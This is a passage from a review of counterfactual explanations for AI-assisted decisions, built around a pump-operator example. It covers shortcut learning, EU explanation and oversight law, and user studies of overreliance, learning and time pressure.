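That comparison comes from Delzer and Bender's *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026). They tested five repair methods on nine versions of the same tasks, and counterfactual knowledge distillation had the highest average group accuracy on six of them. Bender is also the method's lead author, so this is not independent confirmation.

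An ordinary test can easily miss a shortcut. In one version of the cancer task, 98% of the healthy samples came from one hospital and 98% of the cancerous ones from another. The unrepaired model was right on 99% of the validation images, which had the same imbalance. It scored only 55.3% on a balanced test set, and 9.2% in the worst of the four groups.

In another version of this task, counterfactual knowledge distillation left average group accuracy unchanged at 75.4%, but accuracy in the worst group fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. As with the pump formula, someone who checked only the average would not have seen that some cases had become worse.

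Choosing between repaired versions is difficult for the same reason. Most of the validation sets contained only two images from each rare group. A model that gets such images right half the time has a one in four chance of getting both right and looking perfect on that group. Delzer and Bender found that the version with the best validation score sometimes did much worse on the full test set than the best version.

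For the pump model, engineers should therefore seek out the rare combinations, such as healthy pumps with high vibration and failing pumps with low vibration, and keep some of them out of training for the final test. If the archive holds only two such cases, the engineers cannot yet tell whether a repair to the model has worked.

### Asking operators where their own boundary lies

Operators can also write counterfactuals about their own decisions. In *Inverse Counterfactual for AI-Assisted Decision Support*, Ramon Alaman, Lafond and colleagues (2025) tested this with Cognitive Shadow, a system that learns how a particular person decides and alerts them when a new decision departs from their usual pattern. The alerts are meant to catch slips caused by tiredness or distraction.

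The 44 participants were university students and employees, not pilots. They decided whether an aircraft facing bad weather should stay on course, divert left or right, or climb. Each first made 130 ordinary choices. In 20 further cases, they picked the best and second-best options, then changed one feature of the situation so that they would prefer the second. Someone who ranked diverting left first and diverting right second might lower the fuel needed to divert right until that became the better choice. This "inverse counterfactual" gives the system a case on the other side of the person's decision boundary.

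Every participant wrote the counterfactuals, but the system used them for only half the group. For the other half, it learned from their ordinary choices in the same 20 cases. This comparison tested whether the system learns more from a counterfactual than from another ordinary decision.

On average, learning from counterfactuals did not make the system better at predicting people's choices. In 20 new cases, it predicted 58.9% of first choices when it had learned from counterfactuals and 71.8% when it had not (p = 0.017). Part of this gap may come from differences between the two groups of people. When the researchers trained both kinds of model for every participant, the averages were 63.6% with counterfactuals and 67.5% without, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.06).

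The counterfactuals worked better for people who made small changes. The further the edited option was from the one originally chosen, the less the system gained from it (r = −0.34), and the more often people rejected the system's recommendations. A large edit gives little information about where the boundary lies. These are correlations, and people who make careful edits may also decide more consistently. Most participants found small edits difficult. Ramon Alaman and colleagues plan to have software propose the cases and let people confirm them, a role similar to the expert's in counterfactual knowledge distillation.

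Even a perfect version would teach the system what the operator tends to do rather than what is right. If an experienced operator always runs pumps too long, the system will learn to do the same and raise an alert when the operator is more careful.

### What the law requires

European law gives decision subjects some right to an explanation, and gives operators some power to intervene. In case C-203/22, decided by the EU Court of Justice on 27 February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the General Data Protection Regulation entitles such a person to an intelligible explanation of how the system used their data, and that a complex formula is not enough. It suggested that telling the person the extent to which different data would have led to a different result could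 be enough. Counterfactual explanations and answers to what-if queries both fit that description, but the court did not require either, or ask for the smallest change in the data that would alter the result.

The EU AI Act covers operators more directly. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output, stay alert to overreliance, disregard or reverse a decision, and stop the system. Article 86 gives people significantly affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but it excludes critical infrastructure. If the pump belonged to a public water supply and the model served as a safety component, Article 14 would apply but Article 86 would not. Neither article mentions counterfactuals or gives the operator a right to have the model repaired.

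The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for both articles. In *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, McClune (2026) writes that most global companies now have until December 2027 to comply with the human oversight rules. She complains that nobody has said exactly how to comply, and argues that the systems penalise the person whom the law expects to override them.

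## What experiments show about people's decisions

Overreliance means following an AI's recommendation when it is wrong. A counterfactual explanation might reduce overreliance by making people consider the opposite answer, but it might also make a wrong recommendation more convincing. Researchers have tested both possibilities, mostly on people recruited online, and the results depend heavily on what they measured.

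### Four ways to score an explanation

Studies of explanations usually report one or more of these outcomes:

- **Satisfaction:** whether people say the explanation is clear, useful or trustworthy.
- **Prediction:** whether people can tell what the model will answer in a new case.
- **Accuracy:** how often people's final decisions are right.
- **Reliance:** how often people follow the AI when it is right, and how often when it is wrong.

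Only the last shows whether people catch errors. Suppose the pump model gives advice 100 times and is right 80 times. An operator who always follows it makes 80 correct decisions. A second operator follows 75 of the 80 right recommendations and rejects 5 of the 20 wrong ones, which also makes 80 correct decisions. The two are equally accurate, but only the second caught any errors. When there are two options and the AI's own accuracy is a:

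accuracy = a × (share of right advice followed) + (1 − a) × (share of wrong advice rejected)

An explanation that makes people more sceptical leads them to reject more of the AI's correct decisions as well as more of its wrong ones. Its effect on accuracy therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong, which the experimenter often determines by choosing the cases.

A person who agrees with an AI's wrong answer might have made the same mistake alone, so agreement doesn't show that the AI influenced them. Some studies therefore ask people for an answer before showing them the AI's. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such studies, lists more than a dozen measures, including how often people agree with the AI and how often they switch to its answer.

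### Explanations that people like

People tend to like counterfactual explanations better than causal ones. In *Features of Explainability* (2022), trust scores averaged 26.2 for counterfactual explanations and 20.2 for causal ones (p < 0.001). But a control group that got descriptions without an explanation averaged 23.1, not significantly different from either. Satisfaction scores followed the same order, and again the counterfactual group did not differ significantly from the control group.

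Developers often judge counterfactuals by computed scores instead of asking people. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) compared a range of these scores with people's ratings on three data sets. The correlations were generally weak and varied greatly between data sets.

People's ratings are a poor guide to how well they perform. Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, asked participants to act as career counsellors for students who had been rejected for an internship. The participants chose courses for each student to take before reapplying. Some saw a counterfactual, while others saw a list of the features that had counted most in the rejection. The explanation software had no information about which semester the college offered each course.

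Both explanations led to similar success rates. When the timetable clashed with the counterfactual's suggestion, however, students whose counsellors had seen the counterfactual were accepted later. Showing two counterfactuals led to a higher success rate than the plain list, but students were still accepted later when there was a clash. Participants nevertheless liked the plain list least in every experiment. Most of those who saw counterfactuals focused on getting the student accepted, while those who saw feature-based explanations more often considered speed as well.

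A counterfactual about vibration could mislead an operator in the same way if it drew attention away from something the software has no record of. The Karlsruhe experiment with sliders found a similar gap between people's opinions and their performance.

### Therapists and students with an AI that was often wrong

In *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*, Lee and Chew (2023) tested professionals as well as laypeople. Seven therapists, who averaged about 13 years' experience, and ten students with no experience watched videos of stroke patients raising a hand to the mouth. They judged how complete the movement was and whether the patient compensated with other parts of the body, for example by leaning the trunk. They answered once on their own, and again after seeing the AI's answer and an explanation.

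Each participant worked through eight cases with only a feature-importance chart and eight with the chart and written counterfactuals. For example, one counterfactual was that the model would have rated the movement as limited instead of full if two measurements of the shoulder and elbow had been lower. The AI was wrong in five of the eight cases in each set.

The abstract states that counterfactuals reduced overreliance by 21%. That figure is actually the net fall in wrong decisions of both kinds, 29 out of 136. Splitting the cases by whether the AI was right gives a different picture:

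| Change when counterfactuals were added | Therapists | Laypeople | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice followed | 11 fewer of 35 (−31 points) | 28 fewer of 50 (−56 points) | 39 fewer of 85 (−46 points) |
| Right advice followed | 6 fewer of 21 (−29 points) | 4 fewer of 30 (−13 points) | 10 fewer of 51 (−20 points) |

The therapists rejected wrong advice more often, but their rejection of right advice rose by almost as much. They seem to have become more sceptical of the AI in general and hardly better at telling good advice from bad. The laypeople did become more selective.

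Average trust in the AI fell from 73.8 to 45.2 out of 100 when counterfactuals were added. Lee and Chew see the lower figure as more realistic, since the AI was right in only 37.5% of cases. But trust may have fallen because participants disliked the written explanations. They rated the version with counterfactuals as less useful and more frustrating, and took 75 seconds per decision with it, compared with 57 without counterfactuals.

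Whether this scepticism is worthwhile depends on the AI's accuracy. If the combined rates in the table held for any AI, then adding counterfactuals would change the number of wrong decisions per 100 cases by:

20a − 46(1 − a)

This is zero when a is about 0.7, so an AI that was right 70% of the time would leave the number of errors unchanged. One that was right 90% of the time would lead to about 13 more errors per 100 cases. For the therapists alone, the number of errors would be unchanged if the AI was right about 52% of the time. These figures are rough, because people would probably trust a more accurate AI more.

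They also count both mistakes equally. If following wrong advice did ten times as much harm as rejecting right advice, counterfactuals would still be worthwhile with the AI that is right 90% of the time, because per 100 cases they would stop people from following wrong advice about 5 times and lead them to reject right advice about 18 times.

Another result from the study suggests a smaller benefit. Participants had first answered alone, so Lee and Chew could measure how much wrong advice lowered their scores, on a scale from 0 to 100. The laypeople lost 18.0 points with feature importance alone and 14.0 with counterfactuals added, while the therapists lost 8.6 and 2.8. The laypeople's 4-point difference is hard to reconcile with 28 fewer acceptances out of 50. The laypeople may have been doing better on the cases that came with counterfactuals even before they saw any explanation.

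### Two larger tests with laypeople

Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai (2023) recruited 559 people online for *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?* Each person read 30 profiles of real US defendants and rated from 0 to 10 how likely the defendant was to commit another crime before trial. One group worked alone, another saw a model's risk score, and four groups saw the score with an explanation.

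The researchers graded each rating as 1 minus the squared error. Someone who gave a defendant a 70% risk would get 1 − 0.3² = 0.91 if the defendant reoffended and 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 if not. The model averaged 0.80. The last column shows how much of the gap between people working alone and the model each group closed:

| What the group saw besides the profile | Average grade | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
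| Risk score only | 0.76 | 56% |
| Score and the direction and rank of every feature | 0.76 | 54% |
| Score and the strongest feature in each direction | 0.75 | 47% |
| Score and three diverse counterfactuals | 0.75 | 45% |
| Score and three counterfactuals limited to age, earlier convictions and seriousness of the charge | 0.74 | 38% |

Every group with a risk score did better than people working alone, but no explanation improved significantly on the score by itself.

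When the researchers looked only at cases where the model was wrong, the group shown diverse counterfactuals did better than the group shown only the score (p < 0.05). No other explanation helped significantly. This result is encouraging but fragile, because with four independent comparisons there would be about a 19% chance that at least one reached that threshold by luck. The group shown diverse counterfactuals also did no better overall, so it may have done worse when the model was right, much as the therapists did.

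Participants' comments suggest how the counterfactuals helped some people and not others. One participant usually lowered the rating when a defendant was close to the age at which the model would have given a lower risk. This is sensible because it treats a case near the decision boundary as less certain. Another participant started ignoring the counterfactuals because they involved extreme changes in age or very large numbers of convictions. DiCE had generated them at random, so a search for closer ones might have worked better.

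Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, asked 288 people to accept or reject eight loan applications. Most of the participants had little experience of lending. One group had no AI, one had an AI without explanations, and each of the other four had an AI with a different style of explanation. The AI was right in five of the eight cases, although participants read that it was 83% accurate.

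In Cau and Spano's study, people found counterfactuals harder to understand than feature importance (p = 0.015) but made somewhat more accurate decisions with counterfactuals. The evidence for greater accuracy is weak because its p-value of 0.0149 missed the stricter threshold of 0.01 that Cau and Spano had set because they were testing several hypotheses. Direct comparisons between pairs of groups also showed no significant differences in accuracy.

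They also explored whether the effect depended on the AI being right. They report that counterfactuals increased reliance on correct advice but may have lowered accuracy when the advice was correct. These two effects cannot both have occurred, because with only two options, following correct advice is the same as being right.

The reported coefficients have a simpler interpretation. If the analysis used wrong advice as its baseline, as the description implies, counterfactuals multiplied the odds of a correct decision by about 2.4 when the AI was wrong and left them almost unchanged when it was right. That would be the effect an operator needs. But the analysis was exploratory and included only three cases of wrong advice, so confirming this would require repeating the experiment.

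Most people still missed the errors. Across the whole sample, 77% of decisions matched the AI's when it was wrong, compared with 69% when it was right. The AI's displayed confidence probably explains part of this, because people followed confident advice much more often, and the AI was confident in two of its three wrong answers but only two of its five right ones. Some participants might also have made the same mistakes without advice, but we can't tell because they did not answer before seeing the AI's recommendation.

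### Relying more on the AI

A study can also show that an explanation increases reliance without showing whether people should have relied more, as in the house-price experiment by Röber and colleagues. The experiment compared interval counterfactuals, which give a range for each feature, with point counterfactuals, feature importance and no explanation. The researchers randomly assigned each of the 236 participants to one of these four conditions, although the abstract calls the design within-subjects, which would mean that everyone tried all four.

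The explanations stated what would have made the model predict a price 50,000 lower. The experiment had three stages:

1. For 20 houses, participants saw the AI's prediction and any explanation, then estimated the true price. The interval group came closer than the group without explanations (p < 0.05). The point group (p = 0.079) and the feature-importance group (p = 0.163) did not do significantly better than no explanation.
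2. For 20 more houses, participants estimated both the true price and the AI's prediction without seeing the AI's answer first. The groups did not differ significantly on either.
3. For 30 more, participants chose whether they or the AI should make the estimate. The interval group chose the AI more often than the group without explanations (p < 0.01), but only when they could see all ten features of the house. When three were hidden, the difference disappeared.

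The types of explanation did not differ significantly from one another, although the abstract describes interval explanations as clearly superior. In the first stage, the estimated improvement over no explanation was 0.164 for intervals and 0.123 for points, in standardised units. The p-value for points implies a standard error of about 0.07, so the gap of 0.041 between the two could easily be due to chance.

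Röber and colleagues take the better estimates in the first stage as a sign that people understood the model. But there was no benefit in the second stage, which tested understanding more directly. People may have made better use of the explanation in front of them without learning how the model would treat another house.

The greater reliance on the AI in the third stage probably helped here, because people tended to make larger errors on their own than when they chose the AI. But the researchers did not vary the model's accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show whether the interval group would also have followed a faulty model more often. An operator needs to know this before choosing a display that makes people more willing to follow advice.

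Other evidence suggests that counterfactuals can simply be persuasive. *How People Understand Causal and Counterfactual Explanations*, a thesis from Trinity College Dublin, includes five experiments on risky choices in which an AI proposed an option that people do not typically choose. People were less willing to switch to that option when an AI proposed it than when a human expert did, but a counterfactual explanation led them to switch. Reasonable people can differ about how much risk to take in such choices, so the experiments cannot show whether switching was a mistake. If the pump model wrongly advised against a shutdown, a persuasive explanation could make the operator more likely to agree.

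### Learning to do without the AI

Explanations can also help if they teach people enough about the task to notice later mistakes themselves. Several experiments test this with a game called the Alien Zoo. *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (2022) introduced the game, in which players feed plants to aliens and have to discover which diet works. At intervals, players see a summary of their past choices, and some also see a counterfactual about a different choice.

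*For Better or Worse* (2023) compared counterfactuals about better and worse outcomes. One group of players learned which choice would have produced more aliens, another learned which would have produced fewer, and a third got a mixture. A control group got no explanations. Players told about better outcomes outperformed the control group from the fourth round, the worse-outcome group from the seventh, and the mixed group from the eighth. Players told only about worse outcomes did not differ significantly from the control group.

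This is probably because a better outcome shows the player a choice to copy, while a worse one only rules a choice out. In the pump room, however, neither "keep running" nor "shut down" is always better, and the operator wants whichever is right for this pump. So a counterfactual that reaches the more convenient answer is not equivalent to the helpful ones in the game.

Another experiment, *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (2022), found that players learned more from the closest counterfactuals than from plausible ones. Small changes may make it easier to see which plant matters. But the setting was abstract, and players had no experience they could use to recognize an unrealistic combination. An experienced operator might dismiss an impossible pair of readings unless they suspected a sensor fault.

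Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) tested explanations aimed at a mistake the person was likely to make. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, they asked people to choose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters such as Natalie, who is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI suggested pilates for her, with the explanation that many people would choose resistance training, which may build muscle better, but that pilates does more for flexibility.

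To produce such explanations, the researchers trained one model on an expert's choices and another on laypeople's. Software compared the two models' suggestions and listed how each was better, and a language model turned the list into prose. These explanations are contrastive but not counterfactual, since they do not state what change to Natalie would alter the advice. However, they do compare the advice with an alternative that the person may really have in mind.

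The analysis covered 628 people in five groups. Everyone did 5 tasks alone, then 14 with their group's form of support and then 5 more alone. The last five measured learning, after adjusting for each person's starting level:

| Support during the middle tasks | Correct answers afterwards |
|---|---|
| No AI | 32% |
| AI with reasons for its choice only | 39% |
| AI compared with a randomly chosen exercise | 41% |
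| AI compared with the person's own answer | 43% |
| AI compared with the predicted human answer | 47% |

People who saw the AI's choice compared with a prediction of their own answer learned more than those who saw only the AI's reasons (p = 0.02), and their decisions were no less accurate while the AI was helping. The advantage over a comparison with a randomly chosen exercise was only marginally significant. Using the person's actual answer instead of the predicted one did not significantly improve on giving reasons alone.

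The AI was right in 10 of the 14 tasks. In the other four, it recommended the incorrect exercise that the model of laypeople ranked highest, and the explanation compared it with another incorrect exercise. The explanation therefore gave reasons to prefer one wrong answer over another, without indicating the right one. Buçinca and colleagues tested learning only immediately afterwards, so the gains may not last.

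In a control room, the equivalent would be to find out what new operators most often get wrong. If they tend to ignore vibration while a bearing is still cool, the display could show why this pump needs attention despite its temperature. That could teach operators a useful rule, but only if the engineers know the rule is true of the pumps as well as the model.

### Why the results differ, and what carries over to operators

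The studies disagree partly because they compared different things. Lee and Chew added counterfactuals to feature importance, while the other studies of advice mostly tested each explanation separately. Lee and Chew's participants also had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, which may have made them readier to resist it. In both their study and the loan study, the AI was wrong much more often than it would normally be. This makes overreliance easier to measure, but it also gives sceptical people an advantage they might not have at work.

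The evidence available to participants also matters. In the loan study, people saw the same facts about the applicant that the model used, plus the AI's output. The defendants' profiles contained the model's inputs plus only race and gender. A counterfactual could make participants doubt a recommendation, but they had almost no other evidence to settle the doubt. Lee and Chew's participants, by contrast, could watch the patient move and compare that with the AI's score.

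An operator with a handheld meter can also collect new evidence. Participants in these experiments could not, so the results may underestimate how useful a counterfactual is for deciding what to check. The experiments tested whether reading a counterfactual improved people's judgements, not whether it helped them find a faulty sensor.

Expertise probably affects the results too, but does not always improve them. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) studied decisions about whether a tutor had praised a student appropriately. Novices followed the AI more than experienced people did, which made them more accurate overall but also more likely to accept its mistakes. An organisation that judged its staff only by overall accuracy might therefore rate the novices as better supervisors. In most conditions, people working with the AI were less accurate than the AI alone, which was right about 80% of the time.

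In Lee and Chew's study, wrong advice reduced the therapists' accuracy less than the students', but the therapists became much more likely to reject right advice when counterfactuals were added. The study had only seven therapists, with 35 decisions about wrong advice in each condition, which is too few to show how therapists in general would respond, let alone pump operators.

More recent studies of professionals do not always measure decisions. *CHORAL* (2026) asked clinicians to rate a team of AI agents that interprets patients' health data, compared with a single agent. The clinicians rated the team higher for helping them distinguish trust from verification (5.11 against 4.61), but their ratings of how far they could rely on each as a clinical reference did not differ significantly. Some found it helpful to see that the system had considered several interpretations. The system's explanations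 were not counterfactuals, and the ratings do not show whether the clinicians would have caught a wrong interpretation.

The Alien Zoo game uses a subject nobody knows, because existing knowledge and beliefs can affect how people use an explanation. This makes the game better for comparing explanations than for predicting what experienced staff will do. Operators already have beliefs about their pumps, some of them wrong. If a counterfactual contradicts one of those beliefs, they may check whether it is right or ignore it.

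Operators also see far more explanations than any participant did. Cau and Spano's participants finished in 18 minutes on average, so the study could not show what happens when a display becomes routine. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested counter-explanations, which argue against the AI's recommendation. Showing them only when people's trust was high reduced overreliance by 10% to 23% and improved accuracy by 8% to 20%. Showing them every time helped less, and in one setting people with high trust did worse than with no counter-explanations. The researchers suggest that people may examine such arguments less closely when they always appear. The same could happen with counterfactuals if the pump software attached one to every alarm.

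## Counterfactual explanations under time pressure

In most of these experiments, people could take as long as they liked over each decision. Counterfactuals added 18 seconds to the average decision in Lee and Chew's study, which did no harm because nobody was waiting for the answer. The same delay could use up time that the pump operator needs to check a sensor.

### Ninety seconds at the pump

Suppose the pump stops automatically 90 seconds after the alarm unless the operator overrides the model. In that time, the software has to compute the counterfactual, and the operator has to read it, check the reading it names and act. Reading takes 10 seconds, and comparing one sensor with a handheld meter takes 60. That leaves

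90 − 10 − 60 = 20 seconds

for computing and acting. Checking both sensors would bring the total to at least 130 seconds, so the operator can check only one, and will probably choose the one in the explanation.

The ranking of the counterfactuals therefore determines which error the operator can find. Suppose the vibration sensor again reads 2 mm/s too high and the temperature sensor is accurate. If the software measures distance with the spreads from this one pump, it shows the counterfactual for vibration. The operator measures 5.0 mm/s and keeps the pump running. If it uses the spreads from the whole fleet, it shows the one for temperature. The operator confirms that the bearing is at 84 °C but has no time left to check the vibration, and the pump stops because of a false reading.

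Neither ranking accounts for how often each sensor is wrong. Suppose the plant has records of 200 earlier checks on each sensor. The vibration sensor read at least 1.8 mm/s too high in 16 of them, and the temperature sensor read at least 9 °C too high in 4. Only errors this large would reverse the advice on their own. Checking vibration would therefore find such an error about 8% of the time, compared with 2% for temperature. If both checks take equally long, the software should rank the counterfactuals by these chances instead of by distance.

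A single check can also miss two moderate errors that change the model's advice only when both are corrected. If the true values are 6 mm/s and 80 °C, the score is 0 and the model would let the pump run. But if an operator has time to correct only the vibration, the score is 0.4 and the model still advises a shutdown.

The counterfactual takes almost no time to compute for the pump's simple model. With a large model, it could take most of the 90 seconds, or more. The range counterfactuals that took minutes to compute for a random forest would appear after the pump had stopped.

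### Which explanation people want in a hurry

People are slow at working out what would change a decision. *Features of Explainability* describes an earlier experiment in which participants had to say whether changing one input would alter a system's recommendation. They took longer, found the task harder and made more mistakes than when they only had to predict the recommendation. A counterfactual explanation gives operators the answer, which saves them some of this work. But if the situation changes, they have to do similar reasoning themselves, for example to judge whether 5.2 mm/s would still be enough now that the bearing has reached 85 °C.

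In pilot studies for *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), time limits made people much less accurate, because as time ran out they preferred giving some answer to giving none.

Trapp and colleagues compared causal and counterfactual explanations in a range of situations, some of them urgent. They recruited 17 people through personal contacts and showed them six illustrated scenes in which a device in a smart home or office did something confusing. For each scene, participants ranked a causal explanation, a counterfactual one and no explanation.

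Neither causal nor counterfactual explanations were clearly more popular overall. People tended to prefer causal explanations in the urgent scenes, and counterfactuals when they wanted to change what the device was doing. After the last scene, they rated the language of the causal explanations as much clearer (an average of 4.24, against 2.94 for counterfactuals), but rated the content almost equally (3.53 for causal, 3.65 for counterfactual). Trapp and colleagues suggest that people under time pressure prefer causal explanations because they take less effort to understand.

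This is the most direct evidence on the question, but it is weak. The scenes described urgency without imposing a deadline, and the study measured what people preferred, not what they understood or decided. The paper gives no figures for the effect of urgency. Causal explanations did best in the opening scenes, which were urgent or simple, so participants may have preferred them because the situation was simple or because they were not yet used to counterfactuals.

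The content of the explanations may also have mattered. In the second scene, the causal explanation was that a meeting room was locked because it was before 8:30 a.m. The counterfactual was that the room would be open if it was not before 8:30 a.m., which is the same information in a more roundabout form. Nobody can change the time, yet the paper gives this scene as an example of a counterfactual that people can act on.

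Better wording might narrow the gap in clarity. The software's sentence template produced phrases such as "if the plant lights were not off". A pump display could avoid sentences and show "7.0 mm/s: stop" above "5.2 mm/s or less: run". Brevity alone probably doesn't explain the preference for causal explanations, since participants who said they generally liked short explanations chose counterfactuals more often.

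### What a timer does to people who have AI advice

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) used a timer to put participants under time pressure. Participants acted as doctors to sick aliens and chose a medicine for each by applying rules to its symptoms. The AI recommended a medicine and gave one reason, a symptom that led to that medicine under the rules. It recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. The timer allowed 60 seconds per patient and turned red at zero, but participants could still answer after that.

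In the main comparison, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with the timer or without it. Some saw the recommendation immediately. Others answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. A third group got a random mix of these two arrangements and no help at all. Overreliance here means choosing the AI's medicine when it was not the best one:

| When the advice appeared | Overreliance, no timer | Overreliance, timer | Seconds per patient, no timer | Seconds per patient, timer |
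|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 41% | 59% | 76 | 41 |
| After the person's own answer | 36% | 44% | 79 | 55 |
| Random mix, including no advice | 50% | 44% | 76 | 54 |

With the timer, people who saw the advice immediately were the fastest, but they accepted poor advice significantly more often than people without a timer (p = 0.008). People who answered before seeing the advice took 14 seconds longer per patient and overrelied on it less (p = 0.04).

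Average scores hardly reflected this, falling only from 0.77 to 0.74 out of 1 for people who saw the advice immediately. The AI failed to recommend the best medicine 40% of the time, so an 18-percentage-point rise in overreliance means people accepted about 7 more poor recommendations per 100 patients. Some of those still earned half marks because the medicine was acceptable. The timer lowered scores much more for people without AI, from 0.66 to 0.51, so even imperfect advice helped when time was short.

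In an earlier experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute periods with and without a timer. The timer did not significantly increase their overreliance on advice that appeared immediately (p = 0.13). One reason may be that people who had worked with the timer kept up the same pace after it was removed. Operators who are used to urgent alarms might likewise skim an explanation even when they have time to read it.

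The best time to show advice may depend on the person. Swaroop and colleagues split participants into a half that overrelied more and a half that overrelied less. On hard cases with the timer, the half that overrelied more scored 55% when they saw the advice immediately and 70% when they answered first. The others were about equally accurate either way, and faster when the advice came first. This analysis was exploratory, but overreliance early in the session did predict overreliance later, so software might be able to adapt to each operator.

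Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, varied the pressure and the explanation. They asked 302 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was wrong half the time. One group saw no explanation. Another saw highlights on the words that mattered most to the AI, a form of feature importance. A third group read a reason written by ChatGPT, which could produce one for either answer. In the timed rounds, a correct answer earned a bonus only if it came within 30 seconds.

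The type of pressure significantly affected accuracy, which was lowest in the timed rounds. In both groups with explanations, people under the time limit corrected fewer of their own mistakes after good advice and abandoned more of their correct answers after bad advice. These averages fit better with people getting worse at telling good advice from bad than with Haduong and Smith's conclusion that time pressure made people rely more on the AI. More reliance would have led people to correct more of their mistakes after good advice. Even the better-fitting explanation is uncertain, because pressure did not significantly predict either measure of reliance in the statistical models.

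Participants also hurried more than they needed to, taking about 20 of the 30 seconds they had. An operator who used the same share of the time at the pump would decide after 60 of the 90 seconds, 10 seconds before the meter check was complete. The display might help by showing that there is still time for one check, instead of only counting down.

Both studies used explanations that gave reasons for the AI's answer, not counterfactuals. A counterfactual might make people under time pressure more sceptical, or they might ignore it. No published experiment seems to vary both the time limit and the presence of counterfactuals. Greinecker's master's thesis, *Investigating the Temporal Aspects of AI Explanations*, used a design that would suit such a test. It gave 239 people picture puzzles with AI suggestions, set a time limit for half the decisions, and showed different groups different information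 about the AI.

### Air traffic controllers

Researchers have tested several kinds of explanation on air traffic controllers, who are trained to decide quickly, but most of this work did not involve counterfactuals.

Hurter, Degas and colleagues, in *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, tested 11 experts, mostly instructors, and 10 students near the end of their training. An algorithm proposed new routes for aircraft that were on course to come too close to each other. The controllers saw its proposals in three forms:

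- **Plain display:** only the proposed routes and the instructions to give to the aircraft.
- **Heat map:** the same proposal with coloured areas showing which other routes would be safe or dangerous.
- **Storyboard:** the proposal step by step, possibly with a less efficient alternative, and what the controller would have to do if they did not act at once.

Only the storyboard contained counterfactual elements, mixed with other information. For each conflict, controllers watched the traffic for 45 seconds, studied one display for 30 to 60 seconds and drew their own solution.

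All 11 experts and 6 of the 10 students preferred the plain display. The experts preferred it mainly because it was easy to understand and let them decide faster. Across both groups, controllers understood the plain display better than the storyboard (p = 0.030) and found it more acceptable (p < 0.001). Some warned that a controller might become absorbed in the details and lose track of other aircraft.

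The plain display had an advantage because it resembled tools the controllers already used. The ratings also don't show which display would best help someone reject a bad proposal. Although the storyboard did poorly, one of its parts might still be useful alone. When time is short, it is valuable for a controller to know what they would have to do after a delay. For the pump, the equivalent would be an estimate of how long the operator can safely keep checking. That would require a prediction of how the bearing will behave, which a counterfactual about the model's advice does not provide.

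*Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (2026) adds brain recordings, apparently from the same 21 controllers, so it is not independent evidence. It reports lower mental workload (p = 0.034) and greater willingness to use the AI (p = 0.048) with the heat map than with the plain display. Hurter and colleagues had combined answers to the same two questions and found the plain display significantly more acceptable (p = 0.033). This contradiction makes it hard to rely on either result. The researchers did not vary the time available, so the lower workload might not carry over to more urgent conflicts.

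Westin, Borst and colleagues, in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, ran simulations with 34 air traffic controllers in Italy and Sweden and analysed the results of 32. An AI advised turning one of two aircraft that were on a collision course. The advice appeared in three forms, none of them counterfactual: a line, a line with a diagram of safe and unsafe headings and speeds, or the line and diagram with a text that included the distance the AI aimed to keep between the aircraft.

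Adding explanation had no significant main effect on any of the measures, which included acceptance, workload and response time. If anything, controllers reacted less favourably when they got more information, possibly because they could see more easily how the advice differed from what they would have done. In one Italian scenario with the fullest explanation, the median change to the planned distance was zero among controllers whose usual separation distance was close to the AI's and 2.57 nautical miles among those who preferred a different distance.

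Each of these groups had just nine people, and the researchers made many such comparisons, so the result is only suggestive. But it supports their argument that an explanation should help controllers make an informed decision, whether or not they accept the advice. An explanation that leads a controller to override bad advice is useful, even though it lowers the acceptance rate.

In *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (2025), Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues asked when air traffic controllers (ATCOs) want an explanation at all. They interviewed eight licensed controllers for two to three and a half hours each about an imagined busy sector in which an AI proposed a solution to a conflict, but the controllers did not have to make decisions under time pressure.

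All eight controllers wanted explanations for writing reports afterwards, and seven wanted them for explaining a decision to a supervisor. Six wanted them for learning from the AI, and six for understanding why it treated two similar conflicts differently. Only half wanted one when they disagreed with the AI, and seven saw no need for one when they agreed. But the controllers ranked safety as the most important purpose, and reports and talking to supervisors as the least important. Explanations were most popular for these last two tasks, perhaps because they leave time for reading.

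The controllers disagreed about explanations during live work. One said there was usually no need for an explanation after rejecting advice. Another thought an explanation could completely change a decision by revealing something the controller had missed. Several wanted to control when explanations appeared, for example with a "Why?" button or an option to show what would happen if they accepted the advice, which is a kind of what-if query.

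### Making the explanation fit the time

Designers could save time in at least four ways. Nobody seems to have tested any of them with counterfactuals and a real deadline, so the evidence is indirect:

| Remedy | Time saved at the pump | Main risk | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute answers in advance | Computing time | The answer may be out of date | None from user studies |
| Show one counterfactual, not several | About 10 seconds for each one left out | It may name the wrong sensor | None with a time limit |
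| Show it only on disagreement | Reading time when the operator agrees | Both may be wrong | Interviews, and timed tests of answering first |
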